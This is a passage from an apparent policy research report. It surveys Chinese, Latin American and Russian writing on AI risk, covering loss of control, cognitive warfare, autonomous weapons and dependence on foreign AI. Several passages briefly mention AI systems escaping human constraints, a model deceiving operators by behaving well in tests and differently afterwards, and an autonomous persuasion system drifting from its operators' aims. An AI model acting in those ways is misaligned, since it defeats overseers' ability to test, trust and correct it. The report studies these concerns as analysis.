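| "loss of control" | Framework 1.0, on real-world risks | A system that fails after improper use or an attack |
| "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" | Framework 2.0 | Weapons expertise that terrorists could obtain |
| "vying with humanity for control" | Framework 2.0 | An AI system that seeks power |

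The first phrase comes from a CSET translation. Officials could report great progress towards the goal it describes by replacing American chips with Chinese ones, but this would not make the AI running on them any easier to control.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports that Chinese literature had no definition of *shikong* for AI. It therefore starts from the word's ordinary meaning and finds two dimensions. In the first, a person or machine fails to operate by the established rules or as people wish. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The first is close to misalignment, and the second is close to what alignment researchers call loss of control. The agent that went to the coin's old spot shows only the first, because its trainers could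 still switch it off.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi himself used the word *shikong* (loss of control) when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) calls for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" that is "always under human control". He wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it under control. Near the end of the Chinese text, he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures to prevent loss of control.

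DigiChina considers this explicit reference new, and thinks Xi probably meant AI systems that go wrong. But the idea had already appeared in Chinese diplomacy in 2023, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. Xi had also told Party leaders in January 2026 that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to a news story that Telecomlive reposted as *Move fast, but obey the rules*.

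In the speech, Xi asked for measures against loss of control, but did not say how it might happen or how bad it would be. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, may overstate this by saying that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". The memo's quotation also leaves out the first two parts of the sentence, in which Xi asks countries to keep AI on a beneficial course and to calibrate regulation precisely. MIRI collected statements that support cooperation, so the memo can't show how typical they are.

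Most of the speech is about development. Xi promised poorer countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and called AI a new engine of economic growth. In the paragraph that mentions human control, he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials often make about American export controls. He asked governments to attend to "inherent and secondary risks". TC260 uses the same Chinese words, *neisheng* and *yansheng*, for its inherent and derivative risks, so the Framework's categories seem to have reached the Party's top leaders.

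### The *Qiushi* essay

The Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, went further in November 2026. Its essay on responding to the challenges of global AI governance, signed Qing Yuan, first describes dangers people create with AI. Criminals had used open-source tools to forge recordings of politicians and alter historical footage, and had attacked water and power systems in several cities. Military AI shortens the time for decisions, so an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict.

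The essay then describes loss of control much as an alignment researcher might. It calls it "more alarming still" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves or build better successors, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that this could even threaten human survival. On 27 November the journal's website published an extract that included this passage, under the title *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*

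Publication in *Qiushi* means that the idea is acceptable at a high level of the Party. However, the essay gives no example of a model escaping constraints and spends more space on inequality. It cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and receive 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan also accuses "certain countries" of treating AI too broadly as a security matter, although in the terms of securitisation theory the essay itself makes one of the largest securitising moves possible.

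Qing Yuan's remedies don't match the warning. The essay proposes research on trustworthy AI, tools to trace software flaws and detect deepfakes, and emergency systems that would keep AI under human control. Because rival governments distrust each other, it recommends that they begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may well build trust, but it postpones work on the danger that Qing Yuan finds most alarming, and an intelligence explosion could happen before that work begins.

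### An AI Chernobyl

Chinese academic writing on national security sometimes treats an AI disaster as an industrial accident. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, uses Chernobyl as a metaphor in *From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance* (2025). Weng thinks existing research is too narrowly focused on the process leading to an accident and its immediate results. He wants it to also cover the people and organisations responsible and the effects on later generations.

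This gives him three standards for a "bottom line" in AI safety:

1. Transparency, so that investigators can tell who was responsible. It covers algorithms, data flows and the interaction between people and machines.
2. Prevention, through safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and backup systems that can tolerate a fault.
3. Interruption, which stops harm from passing to later generations. Weng's examples are energy consumption, "ethical debt" and the breakdown of social ties.

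Any safety engineer would recognize the second standard, and much of it resembles the frontier safety policies that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The analogy is limited because a capable AI system, unlike the Chernobyl reactor, might mislead its operators by behaving well during a test and differently afterwards. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

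The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also starts from older fields of security. In a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, it compares AI with network and data security and finds that AI's risks take more varied forms, its defences are still experimental and its safety is harder to test. The institute describes safety as a core to be built into the "flywheel" of development so that the industry can grow sustainably, an argument that an official in charge of economic growth could accept.

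### Two studies of official documents

Comparisons of Chinese and American policy texts have reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile. Guo and Zhang found that the two governments mean different things by "safety", while *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that the governments share many concerns.

Guo and Zhang used policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window 15 terms long through each text, one term at a time, and counted which terms shared a window with "safety" or *anquan*. To see whether two terms, *x* and *y*, occurred together more often than chance would predict, they calculated normalised pointwise mutual information:

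NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))] ÷ −log P(*x*, *y*)

P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they appear only together. In the Chinese texts, the term most closely associated with *anquan* was "stability" (0.24). In the American texts, "safety" was associated with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), and in the European Union's texts, it was associated with "health" (0.52).

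Guo and Zhang also looked for the terms with the best-connected neighbours. In China these terms concerned generated content and its labelling, and in the United States they were areas of use such as education, employment and finance. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name, so agreement on principles won't produce compatible rules.

There is very little evidence for the American half of this contrast. "Robustness" occurs in 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety", compared with about two expected by chance. But a single mention of a word produces 15 windows, because the window moves one term at a time. The findings for "robustness" and "reliability" therefore each seem to depend on a single mention of the word. NPMI gives high scores to rare words like these. In a plain count, the American texts connect safety much more often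 with "harm", which occurs in 147 of the 280 windows that contain "safety".

The Chinese result is stronger, at about nine mentions of "stability". *Anquan* appears in 128 of the 135 windows that contain "stability", compared with about 50 expected by chance. But "stability" appears in only 6% of the windows that contain *anquan*, too rarely to justify Guo and Zhang's claim that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous" with keeping social order. They don't list their documents or say how many there were, so nobody can check whether they compared similar kinds of text. They acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

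Siddiqui and colleagues read 44 documents in the original languages, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They extracted 430 passages and sorted them into categories adapted from an American database of AI policy. Then they judged how far the two countries agreed on each of eight risks:

- Strong overlap: limited transparency for users, and poor reliability.
- Moderate overlap: lack of robustness, bias, lack of explainability, dangerous capabilities, and weak cybersecurity.
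- Weak overlap: privacy.

These grades depend on judgement. Two authors graded each case separately and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not measure how often graders agreed. The samples also differ, with 13 of the Chinese documents coming from companies, compared with only three of the American ones. The American side depends heavily on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

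A larger problem is that the list of risks has no category for social stability or ideology, so a Chinese text could devote half its length to political content with little effect on the result. Siddiqui and colleagues used a mostly American list of concerns to look for common ground, which made them likely to find some and to miss concerns found only in Chinese texts.

One of their examples shows how both studies can be partly right. Chinese and American evaluators both test whether a model will help someone make dangerous chemicals. In the American documents, the question is how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities. A Chinese state institute's test put hazardous chemicals under "content security", with gambling and pornography. If both tests included the same question, the American evaluators would want to know whether the model's answer gave more help than an internet search,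 while under the Chinese heading it would matter mainly that the model had produced forbidden text.

Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in Chinese documents about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade oversight, but much more discussion of loss of control in American ones. They collected the documents in April 2024, five months before the first version of the Framework. The gap has probably narrowed since then, though nobody seems to have repeated the count.

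### Where alignment comes on the list

Chinese sources other than the appendix to version 2.0 also address alignment. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in which they promised to test their models throughout their use, including with "alignment checks". In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that developers should not cross, including some for loss of control. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council in 2023 that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind.

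Chinese official texts do not give loss of control over AI a fixed place. They listed it last among ethical risks in 2024, made it part of a governing principle in 2025, and presented it as the most alarming danger in *Qiushi* in 2026. It has quickly become more prominent in officials' writing, but it still ranks well behind political content in the binding rules.

Political security and human control also overlap, because work on making models follow instructions can serve both. A model that dependably upholds core socialist values is aligned in the narrow sense that it follows its developers' instructions. In his speech, Xi calls for shaping the values of AI with "humanity's common values", in a passage about cultural diversity, but he does not say who decides what those values are.

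They could still conflict over honesty. Overseers need a model to report truthfully so they can tell whether it is hiding something, but a developer who trains it to repeat an official account of history is teaching it to withhold what it knows. Experiments could test whether that training would also make the model less truthful with its overseers, and Chinese laboratories have an unusually practical reason to run them.

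## Which AI threats do Latin American defence scholars describe?

Latin America's armed forces are unlikely to fight a great power, and none of the region's companies builds the most capable AI models. The officers and academics who write for its war colleges and defence universities are therefore mostly concerned with AI that other people control. They expect foreign governments, guerrillas and criminals to use it against their societies, and they worry that their own forces will have to buy it from abroad. They take much of their vocabulary from NATO, Spain and, more recently, China, and have adapted it to countries whose armies have fought guerrillas at home far more often than foreign troops.

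### Multidimensional security

Meeting in Mexico City in October 2003, the members of the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted a Declaration on Security in the Americas. It describes security in the hemisphere as multidimensional, covering terrorism, organised crime, drug trafficking, corruption, extreme poverty, natural disasters, epidemics and attacks on computer systems as well as military threats. It also treats democracy as a condition of stability. This broad view of security suits a region where wars between states are rare and criminals kill far more people than foreign soldiers do.

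Reyes Salarichs (2025), in *América Latina frente a la reconfiguración de los espacios de poder*, thinks the concept still fits the age of AI. She teaches at the Inter-American Defense College in Washington, which trains officers and officials from across the Americas. She argues mainly that the physical, digital and cognitive sides of a threat are now connected, so states, agencies and businesses need a framework that encourages them to cooperate. Criminal groups in the region, for example, use drones, cryptocurrencies, propaganda and social media to combine force with manipulation, and a military prepared only to repel an invasion would be poorly equipped to deal with them.

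Reyes Salarichs also describes a race between the great powers to build superintelligence. The winner might design biological weapons, break through other countries' cyber defences and take control of their nuclear arsenals. She writes that the main challenge is to ensure that the use of superintelligence in conflicts aligns with democratic and ethical values, and she quotes Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Her sense of alignment differs from that of computer scientists because it concerns the state that owns the system. She mentions that general AI might come to set its own goals, but she stresses the danger of so much power corrupting the people who held it.

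A drawback of multidimensional security is that once poverty and protest count as security concerns, a government can more easily send soldiers to deal with them. The declaration calls for responses from various national organisations, and sometimes from business and civil society, rather than assigning these problems to the army. But it lets each state set its own security priorities.

### NATO's concept in Spanish

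NATO recognises five domains of war: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. François du Cluzel of its Innovation Hub, which studies future forms of conflict, proposed the human mind as a sixth. He and other NATO-linked writers say that an attacker in cognitive warfare tries to change how people think and act as well as what they believe, and can turn each person into a weapon. For example, a man who forwards a false report that soldiers have fired on a crowd becomes part of the attack, even if he believes the report.

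In *La guerra cognitiva y nuevas formas de amenazas a la paz* (2023), Hernández Vargas and Freitas de Souza Lima explain cognitive warfare to Colombian readers. They review definitions from academic and NATO publications, apply them to Colombia, and list what its armed forces could do. Hernández Vargas is a Colombian brigadier general with degrees from three American institutions. Freitas de Souza Lima is a Brazilian air force colonel who studied at Colombia's war college, which published their chapter with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German body close to the Christian Democrats.

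The officers divide cognitive warfare into three kinds of operation. Psychological operations work on what people feel, information operations control what they see, and cyber operations disrupt the technology they use. An attacker may want to influence a population to agree with its ideas, or to destabilise the population by setting groups against one another. The target can be a single leader or a whole society. The officers also borrow from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who analysed war through the relations between people, army and government. If an attacker destroys the trust between these three, the country may collapse from within without the attacker using force.

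Most of this scheme and its main example come from a 2020 paper by Alonso Bernal and four colleagues, published by Johns Hopkins University and NATO's Innovation Hub. In 2016 Russian hackers stole e-mails from the Democratic National Committee, and WikiLeaks published them. The e-mails revealed that party officials had favoured Hillary Clinton for the presidential nomination, and the party's supporters quarrelled over it. Hernández Vargas and Lima conclude that Russia succeeded in influencing how Americans thought and voted, but the US Senate report they cite says only that Russia influenced the election or tried to. The e-mails were genuine, so a unit that looked for false news would have had nothing to refute.

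The same few texts circulate widely in the region. Pacheco (2025), in *La guerra cognitiva, la sociedad y usted*, an essay in the journal of Argentina's defence university, relies on du Cluzel and defines cognitive warfare as the militarisation of public opinion by outsiders to influence or destabilise a nation. The Colombian chapter gives this definition in almost the same words. Hernández Vargas and Lima credit it to Johns Hopkins and three other universities, whereas Pacheco credits it to unofficial work by organisations and universities in his professional networks. The two publications may therefore agree only because both repeat the same NATO-linked paper.

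Pacheco thinks Latin Americans are especially exposed to influence operations because they spend a lot of time online, mostly among like-minded people, and because many of them have had little schooling. He has taught courses on cybercrime to vulnerable groups for three years, and he includes a letter from a 17-year-old pupil who believes that people are under constant attack through their phones from the age of twelve. He also asked several AI tools what NATO means by a "neural weapon". They could not give him a clear explanation, possibly because the concept itself is unclear.

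Work by Spanish authors also reaches Latin America, since it needs no translation. *Taxonomía de la inteligencia artificial en el entorno cognitivo de los conflictos*, by Flores Vivar, Gómez-de-Ágreda and Gómez-López, appeared in a Colombian university's journal. All three work at universities in Madrid, and Gómez-de-Ágreda is also a Spanish air force officer. The paper classifies military and malicious uses of AI by the purpose of an operation rather than by the technology behind it. A chatbot and a network of fake accounts would belong in the same category if both spread the same rumour. The references include Spanish defence studies, the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues on malicious use, and the Asilomar principles, the Future of Life Institute's guidelines for safe and beneficial AI. Some English-language work on AI safety therefore reaches Colombian readers through authors in Madrid.

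### The attacker moves inside the country

Bernal and colleagues define cognitive warfare as something an *external* entity does to a nation. Colombian authors have widened the definition to include enemies at home, which is the region's most important change to the concept.

Hernández Vargas and Lima believe that states and armed groups have waged cognitive war on Colombia since 2017, when the government began carrying out its peace agreement with the FARC-EP, then the country's largest guerrilla movement. They have some evidence of foreign involvement, citing Global Americans, a research organisation, which found that Russian state media in Colombia were most active during social unrest and mainly carried criticism of the government. Chinese media focused on the benefits of trade, and Venezuelan political actors spread disinformation about the Colombian government. Other researchers could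 check such findings by counting articles and posts.

The domestic part is much weaker. The chapter says that after the peace agreement the FARC-EP were reportedly using cognitive warfare to take power, by manipulating protests and destroying the army's legitimacy. The source for this claim dates from 2016, so it can only have been a forecast. The suspicion has a history, because Colombian communists and guerrillas long spoke of combining "all forms of struggle", but that wartime slogan is poor evidence of what former guerrillas did after the war.

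Linares Vásquez makes the claim more firmly in *Entre Datos y Desinformación*, stating as fact that the FARC-EP and the ELN, a guerrilla movement that still exists, have adopted this strategy. A professor at the Universidad de los Andes and a reserve officer in Colombia's air force, he wrote the article for the March 2026 bulletin of a Colombian military school. His eleven references include the 2023 chapter and three works from NATO bodies.

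Linares Vásquez also applies the idea to Ecuador and Chile. He writes that in October 2019 coordinated digital narratives strengthened an uprising in Ecuador that forced the government to leave the capital, and that hybrid tactics in Chile exploited public indignation to sow chaos. (Hybrid threats combine military, economic, political and informational pressure, usually without open war.) But people in both countries had their own reasons to protest, as Ecuador's government had just ended fuel subsidies and Chile's had raised metro fares in Santiago. Coordinated accounts may have made the protests larger or angrier, but showing this would require an estimate of what would have happened without them. The two cases are also weak evidence about generative AI, because few people used it in 2019.

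His account of AI itself is more careful. Like many Chinese officers, he expects it to make influence operations cheaper, better targeted and quicker to adjust to feedback. Low costs would let even a small group sustain a long campaign. Networks of fake accounts could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus, and investigators would find it harder to establish who was responsible and in which country. He also describes what researchers call the liar's dividend. Once people know about deepfakes, they begin to distrust real recordings, as some did in Gabon, and a politician caught on tape can claim it is fake.

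He recommends monitoring disinformation, teaching people to read digital media critically, and making platforms' algorithms more transparent. He also wants Colombia to prioritise its citizens' *soberanía mental* (mental sovereignty). The phrase resembles Ilnitsky's mental security, but here the sovereignty belongs to the citizens. He wants to protect the state as well as citizens' minds, because he also warns that addictive devices will leave young people unwilling to defend their country.

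### An army that defends the nation's identity

Hernández Vargas and Lima give the armed forces a much larger role. They consider the military the only institution that already has every capability needed to detect and resist cognitive attacks, including intelligence services, schools, media, lawyers and museums. The table lists their examples of threats and matching responses.

| Threat | Suggested response |
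|---|---|
| Fragmentation of society | Campaigns to strengthen national identity and cultural values |
| Destabilisation of institutions | Education in respect for the law and support for institutions |
| Manipulation of collective emotions | Better official communication, and a section to counter false news |
| Soldiers' fear of acting because of legal uncertainty | Fuller and more current manuals of procedure |
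| False news | A news programme run by the institution itself |

They also propose "cognitive units" within the armed forces. These units would look for weaknesses in the state, prepare for attacks before elections and protests, trace the attackers, and keep in contact with Meta, Google and Microsoft.

Several of these ideas are sensible. Soldiers need to recognise forged orders, and the chapter calls for legal advice, mutual respect between civilians and the military, and citizens who can protect themselves. But it also proposes communication teams whose messages influence the will and thinking of Colombians. This is close to its own definition of cognitive warfare, except that a Colombian institution would be doing it.

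The chapter treats the division of national identity into gender, ethnic, local and other identities as a real risk to society. On this view, an indigenous organisation that campaigned for land could come under suspicion even if it had spread no falsehoods. The officers also see strategic litigation and legal activism as part of a "legal war" against the forces. Colombia's peace tribunal has found that at least 6,402 people were killed between 2002 and 2008 so that soldiers could present them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Litigation was a way for their families to establish the truth. An army that treats it as an attack will find it hard to learn from the verdicts.

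### Persuasion without supervision

Both Colombian works describe people who use AI as a tool. Meseguer González (2024), in *IA Autónoma en la Guerra Cognitiva*, considers systems that would run an influence campaign largely by themselves. The article appeared in the security journal of Ecuador's armed forces university, although Meseguer González works in Spain and relies mainly on NATO, Spanish and American sources.

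Meseguer González argues that an AI system could handle the whole cycle of profiling, tailored messages and feedback without direct human supervision. He calls this ability his most innovative finding. To support it, he examines influence campaigns during elections in Eastern Europe, bots in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and American military simulations of psychological attacks. He then classifies the systems by their autonomy, intended psychological effect and degree of human supervision.

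His evidence is poor. He presents measurements of a network of bots and human users, then explains that he simulated the numbers as plausible examples of what real studies find. Many of his other cases concern drones and the selection of bombing targets, which have little to do with persuasion. In some of these, by his own account, a person still makes the final decision. The journal lists the article's publication date as 31 December 2024, but the text describes a Ukrainian drone operation from June 2025.

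He still raises a good question. A system that keeps changing its tactics while nobody is watching might stop serving the people who launched it. For example, if an operator tells it to reduce support for a peace treaty and rumours of a coup do this best, the result may be a coup that nobody wanted. Meseguer González comes near this problem when he notes that international law does not settle who is responsible for the harm autonomous systems do to people's minds. But the remedies he proposes are for a human attacker. He suggests software that detects deepfakes and bots, mixed teams of soldiers, psychologists and linguists who would write counter-narratives, and national doctrines that regulate autonomous AI but also provide for its ethical use.

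### Brazilian officers and intelligence analysts

Brazilian authors write about cognitive warfare too. *A ameaça da guerra cognitiva na América* (Nascimento, 2024) presents it as a threat to the Americas and an opportunity for inter-American cooperation. Nascimento, a retired army colonel, works at Brazil's Escola Superior de Defesa and once studied at the Inter-American Defense College, whose journal published the article.

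Ambros (2024), in *Guerra cognitiva e operações cibernéticas de influência*, focuses on how attackers can use cognitive biases as a combat tactic. One such bias is the tendency to accept whatever confirms an existing belief. For example, an attacker who knows that a town distrusts its police can supply a video that seems to justify that distrust. Ambros is a political scientist attached to the school of ABIN, Brazil's civilian intelligence agency, and published the article in the agency's journal.

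Other Brazilian work treats AI as a way to modernise the armed forces or as a measure of national power. Seelig and Migon, researchers at the army's staff college, ask how AI could strengthen command and control as the army plans for the long term. They argue that readiness now requires superior information as well as troops and firepower, a view many Russian and Chinese officers share. Sá, Girardi and colleagues (2025), in *Tendências da inteligência artificial aplicada à defesa*, assess the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats that military AI presents for Brazil. An article published by the Centro de Estudos Estratégicos Marechal Cordeiro de Farias, a research centre at Brazil's war college, describes AI in its title as a new weapon of national sovereignty.

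In its outlook for 2026, Brazil's intelligence agency, ABIN, expects competition over AI to have a lasting effect on relations between "central" and "peripheral" countries. In the same passage, it mentions economic pressure and growing military threats against Latin American countries, including some of Brazil's neighbours. Its concern here is Brazil's position among other states, which is also why many Brazilian authors worry about dependence on foreign technology.

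### Intelligent warfare, seen from Lima

Some ideas in this literature seem to come from China as well as NATO. In *Evolución de la Guerra Inteligente y Desafíos Estratégicos para la Seguridad*, a master's thesis at Peru's army war college, He and Yan (2025) ask what intelligent warfare means for Latin America. The term resembles the Chinese military's "intelligentised warfare", and the authors appear to be Chinese. They thank China's ambassador to Peru and a Peruvian major who translated for them, and much of the research they cite on AI in war has Chinese authors. The thesis shows what a Peruvian military college is willing to teach and examine, but not what Peruvian officers think.

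A study by He and Yan compares Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru between 2015 and 2025. They analysed 25 documents and interviewed four Peruvian army officers, two of them retired. One commands the army's cyber operations, and another took a course at China's National Defence University. They sorted the material under four headings: the effects of intelligent warfare, what states can do about it, gaps in their rules, and competition between China and the United States.

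They begin, like other Chinese writers, by warning that AI leaves commanders less time to decide and makes governments more willing to use force. Latin American countries did not cause these changes but are affected by them. Their forces have no common doctrine and use Russian, French, American and Chinese equipment that does not work together. They also cannot inspect the foreign algorithms they buy, so if a system fails, they may be unable to establish whether the supplier, the operator or an attacker was responsible.

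According to He and Yan, Brazil is well ahead of the others, with Chile and Colombia in the middle. Progress in Argentina and Mexico has been uneven, and Peru has specialised cyber commands but little technology of its own. This ranking is plausible but rests partly on interviews with four officers, all from the army of one of the six countries. He and Yan report that the interviews repeatedly confirmed the published research, but officers from the same army, answering questions based on that research, were always likely to agree with it.

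The thesis also treats China as a source of dependence, giving the Chinese-run port of Chancay in Peru as an example. He and Yan recommend shared military manuals, a Latin American bank for defence innovation, and national programmes to develop algorithms and drones. They also list failures of autonomous systems and unintended escalation among the new risks. These two risks are closer to the concerns of alignment research than most of what the region's defence scholars write about cognitive warfare.

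### From Belén to Geneva

He and Yan found that the region's countries have no specific laws on autonomous weapons or other military AI. Peru's AI law, for instance, does not cover defence. They want laws that guarantee meaningful human control, so that a person who understands the situation decides whether to use lethal force. They also want armed forces to include autonomous weapons in their doctrine. These aims are compatible, because a state can limit a weapon it intends to own, but each new purchase would give it a reason to prefer looser limits.

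The region has been more united in its diplomacy than in its laws. In February 2023, representatives of more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, to discuss the social and humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons. In the Belén Communiqué, they called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding international instrument with both prohibitions and regulations, and said that meaningful human control had to be preserved. Countries with little chance of winning an arms race have good reason to want to prevent one. They have a further reason if Pang Hongliang is right in forecasting that great powers with many robots will attack weaker opponents more often.

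The communiqué would apply to weapons that work as well as those that malfunction. Its signatories object to a machine deciding to kill, even when it picks the person its commander would have chosen. Better alignment might prevent some mistakes, but it would not resolve this objection.

Nobody knows how often such weapons have attacked people. Meseguer González cites a United Nations report for the common claim that a Turkish-made Kargu drone attacked fighters in Libya by itself in 2020. The report describes drones that were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, but does not establish that one selected and killed a person on its own. A treaty that depended on proving this after an attack would be hard to enforce.

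On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The Latin American states had asked for this drafting to begin, but the main demand made at Belén was for legally binding rules, and the governments left open whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

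### Surveillance at home

Critical scholars in the region are less inclined to trust their own armed forces. *Guerra cognitiva*, by Insuasty Rodríguez (2026) of the Universidad de San Buenaventura in Colombia, draws on NATO documents as the officers do, but presents NATO and the United States as leading practitioners of cognitive warfare. In his view, American accounts of the war on drug cartels can justify foreign control over territory and strategic routes in Latin America. He also argues that states use cognitive warfare against their own societies, to discipline or divide them and to contain dissent.

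His concept is as broad as the officers'. It covers memes, the concentration of media ownership and the algorithms that rank news, so almost any powerful communicator could be guilty of it. A NATO paper about adversaries' methods is also weak evidence that NATO uses them. The covert campaign on Chinese social media that Donald Trump authorised in 2019 is a better example because it was an actual operation. The claim that states use such methods on their own citizens needs the same sort of evidence.

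Some of the evidence, at least about surveillance, comes from the conduct of Latin American governments. In May 2020 the Colombian magazine *Semana* revealed that army intelligence units had compiled files on more than 130 people, including Colombian and American journalists. In October 2023 Brazil's federal police searched the headquarters of ABIN, the intelligence agency whose journal published Ambros's explanation of how attackers exploit people's biases. The police were investigating whether agents had used FirstMile, a program that locates mobile phones, to track people without court permission during Jair Bolsonaro's presidency.

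Neither case depended on advanced AI, but AI would make such work much easier. Analysts who once had to read a journalist's posts and record each contact could have a language model do the same for everyone who attended a march. The cognitive units that Hernández Vargas and Lima propose would be busiest before elections and protests. Like the control centres in Russian military writing, they could identify domestic critics as easily as foreign agents.

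Military writers can answer that a country without such units would leave its voters open to influence by whichever foreign government had the best software. That is a reason for someone to look for foreign campaigns, but it need not be the army, and whoever does it needs supervision. He and Yan found no regional system for overseeing military technology and little public scrutiny of how forces use data. They recommend that each state create an agency to inspect the forces' purchases, algorithms and cyber operations. If such an agency had access to a cognitive unit's records, it could tell a court whether the unit had been tracking a foreign bot network or a students' union.

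## Why is dependence on foreign AI treated as a security threat?

Most countries rely on American or Chinese companies for their most capable AI. Authors in Moscow, Beijing and Brasília who disagree about much else see this as a weakness because the supplier, or the government it answers to, could do something hostile, even if neither has done so. Many recommend digital sovereignty, a state's ability to control the data, computing, networks and models its society relies on. Technological sovereignty means nearly the same thing but puts more emphasis on making the equipment at home.

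Authors often run four dangers together:

1. A supplier can cut off access. A hospital that uses a foreign model to read X-rays would lose it overnight if the supplier's government banned the export.
2. A supplier can extract data. In January 2026 the news site Politico reported that the acting head of America's cybersecurity agency had uploaded sensitive files to a public version of ChatGPT. Those files at least went to a company in the official's own country. A Chilean official who did the same would have given them to a foreign one.
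3. A model can carry foreign values. A pupil who asks a chatbot about a border war may get the version of events that is usual in the country where most of its training texts were written.
4. A supplied system can hide faults. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. More than a hundred governments bought its products, including Argentina's, and the two agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages.

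### The cut-off of June 2026

*Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, points out that the United States had for years restricted exports of the chips and tools behind AI, but not foreigners' use of the models. That changed on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and it did so that night.

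Foreign users lost access, but so did Americans, and Anthropic's older models kept working. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) dates the end of the restrictions to 30 June, and Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reports that access began to return the next day.

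These eighteen days are strong evidence that a cut-off is possible, because one government department ended worldwide access to two leading models within hours. Anthropic does not sell its models in Russia or China, so most of the foreign users who lost access lived in countries on reasonable terms with Washington.

The order is much weaker evidence of coercion. Officials made no public demands of another government, and an order that affects American customers just as much would be a clumsy way to pressure a country like Brazil. A later order could target a single country if companies checked users' citizenship. Dean Ball, a former White House official, expected that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models.

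### Join a platform or build one

Russian scholars had been expecting something like this. In *International Competition and Leadership in the Digital Environment*, Bezrukov, Mamonov and colleagues (2021) divided the world's technology into an American and a Chinese ecosystem and asked whether Russia should join one or build its own. (Andrei Bezrukov is a former intelligence officer who teaches at the foreign ministry's university in Moscow.) They wrote that American companies attract users by letting anyone in the world try their products for little or nothing, while China offers low prices and helps pay for other states' projects. They predicted that the Americans would replace this openness with barriers as soon as they began to doubt their dominance.

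*Russia in the Digital World*, published in June 2021 by the same authors, argued that Russia should at least keep the power to make its own decisions in the main areas of national security, and ideally build a competitive ecosystem and lead a bloc of countries that used it. The authors had thought Europeans might be open to Russian ideas about common data standards, since Europeans also fear dependence on both powers, but they recognised that politics could make this impossible.

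The barriers went up within a year. *Technology Sovereignty as a New Imperative of National Sovereignty*, a Russian law article, lists what Russia lost after 2022, including high-tech supplies, international payment systems, foreign platforms and semiconductors. It says these losses clearly illustrate how dependence allows political and economic coercion. They do, but the suppliers left because Russia had invaded Ukraine, not because Americans had begun to doubt their dominance. That reason matters to a third country estimating its own risk. Chile uses many of the services Russia lost and has given nobody a comparable reason to withdraw them, but the June order shows that a country can lose access without having done anything.

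Vladimir Putin revised Russia's national AI strategy by decree in February 2024. One of its principles is technological sovereignty, to be achieved partly by preferring Russian AI to foreign AI. The strategy also aims to increase the computing power of the country's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. Frontier, a single American supercomputer, passed one exaflop in 2022.

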